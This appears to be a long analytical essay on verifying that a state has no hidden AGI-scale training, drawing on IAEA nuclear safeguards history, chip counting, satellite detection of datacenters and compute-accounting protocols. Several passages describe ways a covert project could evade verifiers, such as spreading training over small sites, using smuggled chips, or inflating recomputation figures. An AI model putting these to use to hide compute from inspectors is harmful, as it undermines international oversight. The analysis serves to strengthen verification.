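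The balance did not add up at either of the country's two enrichment plants. The team thought the discrepancy at the pilot plant probably arose because the operators had never measured the depleted uranium carefully, since it was worth so little. In 100 tonnes of depleted uranium, an error of 0.025 percentage points in the uranium-235 content amounts to 25 kilograms, about enough for a bomb. The power consumption, operating logs and registers of material going in and out all agreed with one another and with the declared production, and the team reported no evidence that the list was incomplete.

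The team also asked to see Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert where South Africa had once drilled a hole for a nuclear test. The inspectors saw a metal building that the air force said was used for storage and as a workshop. They took samples and correctly found no evidence of nuclear testing, since South Africa had never carried out the test. But a reader of their report would not have guessed that the site had been prepared for one.

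Six months later, in March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons program. The 1992 report had not mentioned one, as the former IAEA official Olli Heinonen notes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Inspectors have since recalled that they already suspected it, because the country had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. One remembers being relieved that South Africa brought it up first. The report's list of nuclear material may well have been complete, even though it did not reveal that some of the material was for weapons.

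### Why the world accepted the answer

*The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews recorded by the American national laboratory PNNL, helps explain why the inspectors believed South Africa's records. South Africa let them take away samples, and the FBI and agencies from other countries independently dated the paper and ink and all got the right dates. One inspector, who reconstructed fifteen years of operations with a hand calculator, came to recognize each record-keeper's habits and did not think anyone could have faked them.

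After the disclosure, South Africa promised in writing to give the inspectors access "anytime, anyplace". It had kept numbered parts from each bomb, and two inspectors spent about four days in a vault matching the parts to the records. The South Africans did not want weapons experts to see their designs, so the team's leader chose a colleague who could read Afrikaans and was not from a nuclear-armed state. The inspectors then had the weapons records trucked into the desert and burned so that nobody could use them to rebuild the bombs, but they could not be sure that no copies existed.

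In September 1993, after examining thousands of operating records, the IAEA judged it reasonable to conclude that the pilot plant's uranium balance was consistent, given the usual uncertainties in such data. Work on the low-enriched uranium continued. In August 1994, the IAEA confirmed that South Africa had dismantled its weapons. However, South African History Online notes that some independent researchers still question whether the country disclosed all the highly enriched uranium it made. South Africa has never published the exact figures, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004).

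Nobody therefore proved that South Africa had hidden nothing. But the remaining doubt was small and, perhaps as important, nobody was planning to attack the country over it. South Africa was ending apartheid and wanted to end its international isolation, whereas Iraq had recently invaded a neighbor and was still at odds with the United States. The same discrepancy in Iraq's uranium accounts might have counted as a reason for war.

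### What "no indication" means

Experience in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea persuaded the IAEA that it had to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 its members adopted the Additional Protocol. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it and watch it with cameras. A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must also describe its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can wipe surfaces and test the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium. The state may shield sensitive details from inspectors as long as they can still check what they came to check.

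Each year the IAEA reports its conclusions about each group of states. For the best-documented group, it reports that it "found no indication" that the states had diverted declared nuclear material or had undeclared material or activities. From this it concludes that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use, which is called the broader conclusion. Inspectors can report what they looked for and did not find, but the broader conclusion also depends on a judgment about how likely they were to find something if it existed. The agency attaches no probability to that judgment.

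The IAEA is slow to take that step. South Africa brought the Additional Protocol into force in 2002 but first received the broader conclusion in the statement for 2010, according to the Belfer Center. In the latest statement, which covers 2025, 75 states received it, and the IAEA was still evaluating another 63 that had accepted the protocol, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). A year earlier, 45 of the 182 states with an ordinary safeguards agreement had no protocol in force, according to IAEA figures. Without a protocol, the agency can vouch at most for the material a state has declared.

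A state can lack the IAEA's broader conclusion through no fault of its own. Ukraine did not receive it for 2025 because inspectors could not reach some of its declared material, though they found nothing that suggested a weapons effort. Iran, by contrast, did not cooperate, and the IAEA could draw no conclusion about previously declared material at several of its sites.

### How much can go missing

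Inspectors cannot account for every gram of uranium, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA therefore works with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 8 kilograms for plutonium. The figures allow for material lost in manufacture. Inspectors plan their measurements so that they would probably detect the removal of a significant quantity. If the material is ready for use in a weapon, they aim to detect its removal within about a month.

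The significant quantity makes an impossible demand practical by letting inspectors miss amounts too small to make a weapon. Some critics have argued that the figures are too high, since a skilled designer needs less. Even these figures are hard to meet at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its accounts can be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if nothing has been stolen. Inspectors then also have to rely on cameras, seals and surprise visits.

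How much uncertainty a rival can tolerate also depends on how many weapons the state says it has. Coe and Vaynman observe that an agreement limiting a state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limiting it to none. One hidden bomb matters much more if the state is supposed to have none. A state that denies having AGI is like a state that claims to have no bombs.

### When inspection becomes a threat

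Saddam's fear of the inspectors is an example of a wider problem that Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. They think it explains why arms control is so rare. A state will accept inspections and keep its promise only if the inspections reveal enough to make cheating not worthwhile, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it has learned to attack or to gain an edge in an arms race.

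The first condition is much like Bas and Coe's rule for a deal that holds. Suppose a secret weapon would be worth three times the losses the deal avoids, and a secret attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period. If the attempt costs little, inspectors need to catch at least 22 percent of attempts per period. If the chance of success is 30 percent, they need to catch 86 percent. The second condition limits how much a state can safely reveal. A state that could safely reveal only enough for inspectors to catch 60 percent of attempts could make a deal when the chance of success is 10 percent, but not when it is 30 percent. Coe and Vaynman show that without this limit, some level of inspection would always be enough, however tempting the weapon.

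Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily see. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain opposed such inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. France relied on a British promise of help against Germany, and the British cabinet feared that inspectors would show the promise to be empty. A state that wants to prove it is far from AGI would face a similar problem, because the proof would also reveal its weakness to its allies and to any enemy that was not afraid of it before.

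States can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty included a narrower method for one type of factory. A sensor at the exit could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspection body that reports only whether a state has complied, though both sides must trust that nobody has infiltrated it, as the CIA reportedly did with the inspectors in Iraq.

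Vaynman argues in a later book that political upheaval at home can also lead rivals to risk intrusive inspections they would otherwise have refused. South Africa seems to fit this pattern because it opened up to inspectors as its old government prepared to give up power, although it was not making a deal with one particular enemy.

An attack makes the trade-off worse. Iran's nuclear sites were struck in June 2025, and in February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". Whether or not this was the real reason, a state that has just been bombed can plausibly give it. A rival that attacks because it lacks evidence may get even less evidence afterwards.

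### Uranium and AI models

Nuclear inspectors can find physical traces of a program long after it ends. In 2019 and 2020, they found man-made uranium particles at three sites that Iran had never declared, even though Iran had tried to clean the sites up. The IAEA concluded in 2025 that the sites had belonged to a nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s. But the discovery came well over a decade after the program ended, and a rival worried about the next six months would need an answer sooner.

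A trained AI model has no such residue. The South African method depended on uranium-235 being in only one place at a time, but a developer can copy a model any number of times without any material going missing from the building. Deleting a model in front of inspectors therefore proves only that one copy is gone.

Inspectors can count chips much as they account for uranium, but a chip count would leave the same gap as South Africa's list. A state could declare every chip it owned without disclosing what it had already trained on them.

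AI has no equivalent of the significant quantity either. Two governments could agree to tolerate undetected chips or training compute below a certain amount, but they would have to lower that amount as algorithms became more efficient. The 25-kilogram figure has lasted for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. Missing something could also matter more with AI. A country with hundreds of warheads can tolerate a rival hiding enough uranium for one, but a single hidden near-AGI model could soon be running as thousands of copies.

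The trade-off between transparency and security is also likely to be severe. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most intrusive for capabilities that are small, quick to build, possible at many sites and hard to tell from civilian activity, such as cyberweapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the difficulty of distinguishing military from civilian use determines how closely inspectors must look, while the technology's integration into the rest of the economy and the armed forces determines what else they will see. AI is a hard case on both counts, because the same chips can serve a chatbot, a weapons laboratory or an attempt at AGI, and one datacenter may hold the secrets of hundreds of customers.

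South Africa's plant operators kept records to run the plant, years before they expected an inspector, and those records were convincing partly because so many details had to agree. AI developers keep similar logs of their training runs, power use and failed experiments. Digital logs are easier to fabricate than paper records, whose ink can be dated, so they would need support from sources the state does not control, such as an electricity company. Iraq destroyed its weapons without keeping proof, and a state that deletes its logs now may likewise be unable to show later what its chips were doing, even if it has nothing to hide.

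## How much computing power could stay hidden?

A verifier has two ways to estimate the most computing power a covert project could have. It can subtract the number of chips it has located from the number manufacturers have made, or it can search the prover's territory for datacenters.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure their total computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an AI chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A chip that calculates twice as fast counts as two.

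### What hidden chips could train

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so a developer might get 40 percent of that. Over 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, 10,000 H100s would perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

and 100,000 would perform ten times as much. These figures may be low. The speed of 10¹⁵ applies to arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles almost twice as fast. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI hardware.)

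Nobody knows how much training compute AGI would take, and the amount falls as methods improve. Proposed treaties give a rough guide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and ways to verify them. Four set hard limits of between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP on a single training run.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
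|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 × 10²³ | 289 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 hours | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 42 minutes | 29 days |

A verifier can safely overlook a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents if it is worried about runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it cannot overlook even a site with 100 if it is worried about runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

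### Counting the world's chips

Counting AI chips is feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the processors' finest features.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch's count of 20.2 million chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed 1.1 million to Chinese buyers as a group. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners Epoch could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten call these chips, but they are evidently H100-equivalents, because they match the totals in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), where Google's 5 million H100-equivalents make up about a quarter of the world's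 stock at the end of 2025.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, without a known owner. This figure is their judgment of what investigators could achieve, and they treat it as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that size would exceed the loosest of the proposed limits within a month, so the figure alone would not reassure anyone. One state is unlikely to control all the untraced chips, but the count cannot rule it out.

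Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified the sites of only about 15 percent of the total. Its datacenter database has since grown to 96 sites, and Epoch estimates that on December 3, 2026 the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. That range leaves 21 to 70 percent of the capacity at sites the database doesn't include.

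Most of that compute is probably not secret. Epoch relies mainly on public sources and concentrates on large sites, most of them American, that opened in 2024 or later. A government with inspectors and a declaration to check could account for much more of it. Strictly, though, compute is unaccounted for until a verifier has confirmed both where the chips are and what they are doing, and no government has yet done this for a rival.

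Even with perfect records, some chips would appear to be missing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that manufacturers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the chips may not be running in a datacenter until weeks or months later. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so a one-month delay would mean that nearly 2 million were sold but not yet running at any given time. A verifier would need shipping records to distinguish these from diverted chips.

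### A fixed share of a growing stock

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the verifier fails to account for a constant share of the total stock of chips, the hidden computing power grows as fast as the stock.

Suppose inspectors cannot account for 5 percent of the stock of AI computing power. At the end of 2025, that was about a million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's shipments alone should bring the stock to at least 43 million by the end of 2026, and 5 percent of that is over 2 million. If Nvidia's shipments grew another 2.5-fold in 2027, the stock would pass 100 million and the missing 5 percent would pass 5 million. To keep the missing amount at a million, inspectors would need to trace 95 percent of the stock in 2025, nearly 98 percent in 2026 and 99 percent in 2027.

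The United States would find this especially hard as a prover. About 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone there and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At that share, the United States will have roughly 30 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. A declaration covering 99 percent of them would omit 300,000, just enough to perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

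Tracking each new chip from the factory would keep new production from adding to a hidden stock. Inspectors would then have to search only for chips that existed when tracking began, and that stock could only shrink as chips wore out. Two states that might one day want to convince each other that they lack a near-AGI capability therefore have a reason to start tracking early, even if they have agreed on nothing else.

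### Smuggled chips

China's count has a different weakness, which is smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The 90 percent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch used two methods to reach this figure. It first added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted that total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling, arriving at about 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the estimated number of vendors on China's gray market by the volume each one handles, which led to an estimate of about 700,000.

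The two results are close, but both depend on guesses. The largest uncertainty is the share of chip smuggling that investigators detect, which nobody has measured. Epoch assumed it was between 10 and 80 percent, with 25 percent as the middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

One of the largest cases shows how to estimate missing chips by subtraction. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. About 50,000 are therefore unaccounted for, though there is no proof that they went to China. Customs records have similar gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found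 diverted chips in six months of government records and thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

The low and high ends of Epoch's estimate for chips smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than all the compute China had legally bought or made itself. American analysts adding up China's computing power would therefore be uncertain by a factor of about two, even before considering whether Beijing was hiding anything.

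Many smuggled chips are probably scattered among ordinary firms rather than part of a covert AGI project. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Beijing may not know where all the chips are, and the firms that bought them have reason not to expose their suppliers. An honest Chinese declaration could therefore be badly incomplete, and an American inspector who found an unlisted cluster of smuggled chips could mistake it for cheating. The two governments could reduce this risk with an amnesty that let owners register such chips without penalty.

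An agreement would probably miss some chips even with strong enforcement. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain hidden, but stresses that nobody knows. MIRI's draft sets the strictest of the four limits, 10²⁴ FLOP, which even 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents would exceed in three days. The draft would also restrict AI research, so it does not depend on the chip count alone.

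### Chips made at home

China is also making more of its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, its leading chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million in 2026. These chips are much slower than Nvidia's, so they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

Epoch had to infer this number from Huawei's memory supply. It estimated that Huawei could build about 750,000 chips with slower, more plentiful memory, 430,000 with stockpiled or smuggled Samsung memory, and 320,000 with Chinese-made or newly smuggled memory. The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. But a 10 percent error would amount to 88,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

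A verifier can check Nvidia's sales against the records of its suppliers, which are in several countries. Once a state designs and manufactures its own chips, it holds the only complete production records. The verifier would then need inspectors inside the factories to count processors and memory as they came off the line.

Secret chip production is a limited problem for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could run a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because the plants are too large and complex to hide. Huawei still depends on foreign memory, and with only Chinese-made memory its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

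Chinese chips also need more electricity for the same work, which makes a large site easier to find. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a datacenter in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, the figure is about 0.85 kilowatts at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest AI datacenter by compute.

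### Looking for the buildings

Satellites can usually see three features of a large AI datacenter that a warehouse of the same size lacks: rows of cooling equipment, backup generators lined up beside the building, and a substation that connects it to the grid. The datacenter needs the cooling because its chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat.

The features are less distinctive at smaller sites. The table draws mainly on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, which assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

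| H100-equivalents | Power | What satellites can see | What electricity records can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Large halls, long rows of cooling units, a substation | A load the size of a small city's |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | A steady load like that of several hundred known datacenters, and of some factories and hospital campuses |
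| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | A load like that of thousands of datacenters, hotels and cold stores |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a unit the size of a shipping container | Nothing to separate it from millions of businesses |

The difficulty of hiding a site falls most sharply between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 fits in about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use standard cooling equipment, so it looks like many nearby buildings.

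Smaller sites also have fewer permits, company statements and staff. Sales records remain more useful, since they can link chips to a buyer wherever the chips are installed, but they may not reveal the address. Getting electricity records requires help from the utility, which the prover's government may own.

Even very large sites are harder to find than their size suggests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds satellites much less useful for discovering a datacenter than for checking on a known one, because even a large datacenter can look like any other industrial building. The study uses satellite images to follow the construction of a 100 MW datacenter in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer announced that the steel structures were complete, but images taken that month show that the foundations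 were still unfinished.

Epoch usually starts with a news report, a permit or a rumor, then searches satellite images. It found Amazon's datacenters in Mississippi after reading that they were somewhere in Madison County, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. This method works less well in a country that publishes few permits and controls its press. Epoch also notes that Amazon's standard datacenter can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling equipment outside.

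Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state would have difficulty hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that no search could fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

### How firm is the 10-megawatt limit?

The claim that satellites reliably find datacenters above 10 MW, and may fail below that, comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher. In 2025, Clymer built a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognized every datacenter above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

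Four misses are very little evidence, because a program that could find half of all small datacenters would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's performance in that range is unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit depends on one study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

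The result for datacenters above 10 MW may also be too optimistic. Recognizing a datacenter in a test sample is easier than finding one among all the buildings in a country. If a search covered 500,000 industrial buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have 500 false alarms to investigate. A program that recognizes ordinary datacenters may miss one that a government has disguised.

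The computing power that fits below the limit will also grow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that chips each year perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt as the year before. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 40,000 in three years without using more electricity.

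### Many small sites

A state could hide more computing power in several sites than it could in one. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run spread over 20 datacenters with 5,000 chips each. Each datacenter would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Developers already train some models across several datacenters, and Scher and Thiergart expect the technique to improve. They suggest that a government could easily afford the run even if splitting it made it 30 percent more expensive.

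They therefore recommend tracking chips first and datacenters second. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, while hundreds of datacenters worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and most of the datacenter industry's electricity is used for work unrelated to AI. Inspecting every large datacenter would also bring foreign inspectors into buildings that house a government's classified networks.

However, splitting a project across more sites gives the verifier more chances to find part of it. If a search had a 20 percent chance of finding each of 20 sites, and the chances were independent, it would find at least one 99 percent of the time. With a 5 percent chance per site, it would still find one 64 percent of the time. At 1 percent per site, that falls to 18 percent, and the whole project would probably escape. A search that misses most small datacenters could therefore still be likely to find part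 of the project, as long as its chance per site is around 5 percent or more. Nobody has published an estimate of the chance per site when a determined state is doing the hiding.

### Datacenters under water

Some analysts have worried that a state could put a datacenter on the seabed, where satellites cannot see it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether such a datacenter could hold 100,000 H100-equivalents. Existing underwater projects are much smaller. Microsoft ran 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020 and later ended the project. The Chinese company Highlander operates small commercial modules off Hainan.

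Maintaining the cluster would be much harder than powering or cooling it. An undersea cable can carry the 150 to 200 MW it would need, and seawater would take away the heat. But when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians often fix such failures by hand, for example by reseating a cable or cleaning an optical connector. Nobody could do this in a sealed capsule, so the operator would need a great deal of spare equipment and would still lose time.

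If a state built such a cluster, a rival would have trouble detecting it in operation. Teague and colleagues estimate that in most coastal waters the waste heat would warm the surface by less than its temperature naturally varies. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 kilometers, so they would usually have to be inside the state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so the verifier would need a sonar survey of the seabed to identify the source.

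Construction would be much more visible. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the capsules require similar skills. About 60 ships worldwide can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables of the necessary size. Satellites can monitor both the shipyards and the ships. Teague and his co-authors conclude that a state would probably find it easier to hide a datacenter underground or in an ordinary industrial building, though they do not dismiss the underwater risk entirely.

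A datacenter is easiest to spot during construction, when the site is conspicuous for a year or more. Once finished, it changes little from month to month. A verifier that starts looking only after the prover makes its claim may have missed construction, but it can check archived satellite images. The prover cannot alter those images, and many date from before it had any reason to hide what it was building.

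### Using both methods

Counting and searching are more persuasive together, because a hidden project has to evade both. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites have a 60 percent chance of finding a covert site and supply records have a 50 percent chance of revealing that its chips are missing. If the two fail independently, both miss the site 20 percent of the time, so their combined detection power is 80 percent. Finding nothing would then reduce a suspicion of 20 percent to 4.8 percent, as in the earlier example. Adding a third independent source with an 80 percent chance of detecting the site, such as reports from insiders, would raise detection power to 96 percent, the level needed to reduce that suspicion to 1 percent.

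In practice, the same project may evade both supply records and satellites. Chips that smugglers bring in by the hundred are missing from official records, and they are also likely to end up in buildings too small for satellites to pick out. If supply records had only a 20 percent chance of revealing a project that used such chips, and satellites only a 10 percent chance, the two together would have a 28 percent chance of detecting it. A clean result would then lower a rival's estimate of the chance that a project exists only from 20 percent to about 15 percent.

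## Can a state show what its known computers are doing?

A verifier that knew the location of every AI chip in the prover's country would still have to find out what the chips were doing. A datacenter that serves a chatbot could use the same buildings, chips and power lines to train an undeclared model.

The prover has no direct evidence that a training run never happened, but it can try to account for all of a datacenter's computing time. For example, 10,000 chips supply 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the operator can show that permitted jobs used all of them, there was no time left for anything else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this compute accounting. To prove it had trained no model above a certain size, a developer would let a verifier check all its jobs, and would show that none of them contributed to such a model and that together they used its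 datacenters' full capacity.

Compute accounting is easier than proving directly that there were no other jobs, because an operator can prove that a job ran by producing its data and results. But like a chip count, it covers only declared sites and cannot reveal a model trained before monitoring began.

### Shavit's proposal

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, introduced the idea of proving that a training run did not happen by proving which ones did. In this design, each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot, at a random moment, of the model weights held in its memory. It then records a hash of the snapshot, which is a short string of digits computed from the file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and it isn't feasible to recover the file from the hash or find another file with the same hash.

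An operator who hands over a hash has therefore made a cryptographic commitment to the file's contents. The hash doesn't reveal them, but if the operator later changes the file, it will no longer match the hash.

The operator would also keep a transcript of every training run, containing the data in the order it was used, the settings, and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask for the transcript of the run that produced each chip's snapshot. They would then re-run a few short stretches of the training to check that one saved version led to the next.

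Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP spread over a year would occupy about 314 H100s working at full speed. If the prover owned 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to examine about 770 a year for a 90 percent chance of catching the run within a month of its end. A run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP would occupy only 10 chips, and inspectors would have to examine more than 24,000 a year to catch it. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021, would be enough to catch any run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a world with the equivalent of 30 million H100s.

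The proposal depends on security features that many existing chips lack, and an owner with unlimited access to a chip can often defeat them. Shavit also did not resolve how to tell a genuine transcript from a forged one. More recent designs put the monitoring equipment outside the chips, so inspectors could add it to existing datacenters.

### One cycle of checking

Two designs from 2026 fit together. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published at Oxford, describe how to record all the traffic entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, adds the steps that follow. One cycle would go roughly like this:

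1. Devices called network taps sit on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. They compute hashes of everything that passes, including customers' questions, the model's answers and software files.
2. The taps send the verifier only the hashes, which commit the operator to its records. The operator keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of which job produced which part of it.
3. Later, perhaps months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator could not have known which ones it would pick, and can no longer change the records behind them.
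4. The operator feeds those records, with the model and its settings, into isolated computers inside its own datacenter. They check the records against the hashes, repeat the computation and compare the results.
5. The verifier adds up the computing that the listed jobs needed and subtracts it from what the site could have done. The difference is the capacity left over for hidden work.

An operator fails the check if it cannot produce a record matching its hash. If the record matches but the re-run gives a different result, the cause may be a false statement or a technical fault, and the two sides would have to investigate.

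The taps are on the outgoing cables because a state gains little from a hidden job if the results can't leave the building. Guards would also have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a drive, and sensors would have to pick up radio signals. Storing the traffic is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce at most 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a datacenter.

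### How many samples are enough?

If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* at random, its chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose 1 percent of the records are false and the verifier checks 300. The chance that all 300 are true is about 5 percent, so the verifier has about a 95 percent chance of catching the operator.

| False share of records | 100 samples | 300 samples | 1,000 samples | 3,000 samples |
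|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

The total number of records hardly affects how many samples the verifier needs, so 300 work as well for a billion records as for a million. But the verifier needs more samples if a smaller share of the records is false. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false record, it needs about 3/*f*, where *f* is the false share. This makes large sites harder to check, because even a small share of their computing power is a lot. At a site with a million H100-equivalents, 1 percent is 10,000. To catch a hidden job using only 1,000, the verifier would need about 3,000 samples.

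The formula assumes that the verifier picks records at random after the operator has committed to them, and that every false record fails when checked. If re-running exposed only half of the false records, 300 samples would catch the operator 78 percent of the time instead of 95. The formula also counts every record equally, whatever its size. An operator could exploit this by packing its hidden work into a few very large jobs, so the verifier should make a record's chance of selection proportional to the computing time it covers.

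### Work missing from the records

Sampling can reveal false records but not missing ones. An operator could log every customer's job honestly, omit a secret job and claim that the chips running it were idle. To catch this, the verifier has to calculate how much computing capacity is not accounted for by the logged jobs. This calculation is probably the least developed step in the cycle.

Scher and Thiergart explain that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP may really have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the verifier counts only the declared figure, a third of the chips' work looks unexplained. If it accepts the operator's word about the repetition, the operator can exaggerate it to cover a hidden job. Chips also often wait for data, so an honest run at 40 percent of their top speed would leave 60 percent of the site's theoretical capacity unaccounted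 for.

Cankaya's working paper suggests an additional check on memory. The verifier would fill all the unused memory with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it under a tight deadline. A machine with full memory would have no room for a hidden model. The working paper leaves the accounting to other researchers, who have not yet published their results.

Even good accounting might leave too much computation unaccounted for. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, suggests that accounting for more than 95 percent of computation would probably make secret training infeasible with current algorithms. That may be true for one company trying to keep up with its competitors, but it may not be true for a government. The United States is expected to have roughly 30 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If a government could combine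 5 percent of them, those 1.5 million could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

### Protecting trade secrets

No operator would let a rival state read its model weights or its customers' messages. In both 2026 designs, only hashes and short verdicts leave the datacenter. The hashes travel through an optical fiber that splits in two, so the operator can confirm that the taps are sending nothing else.

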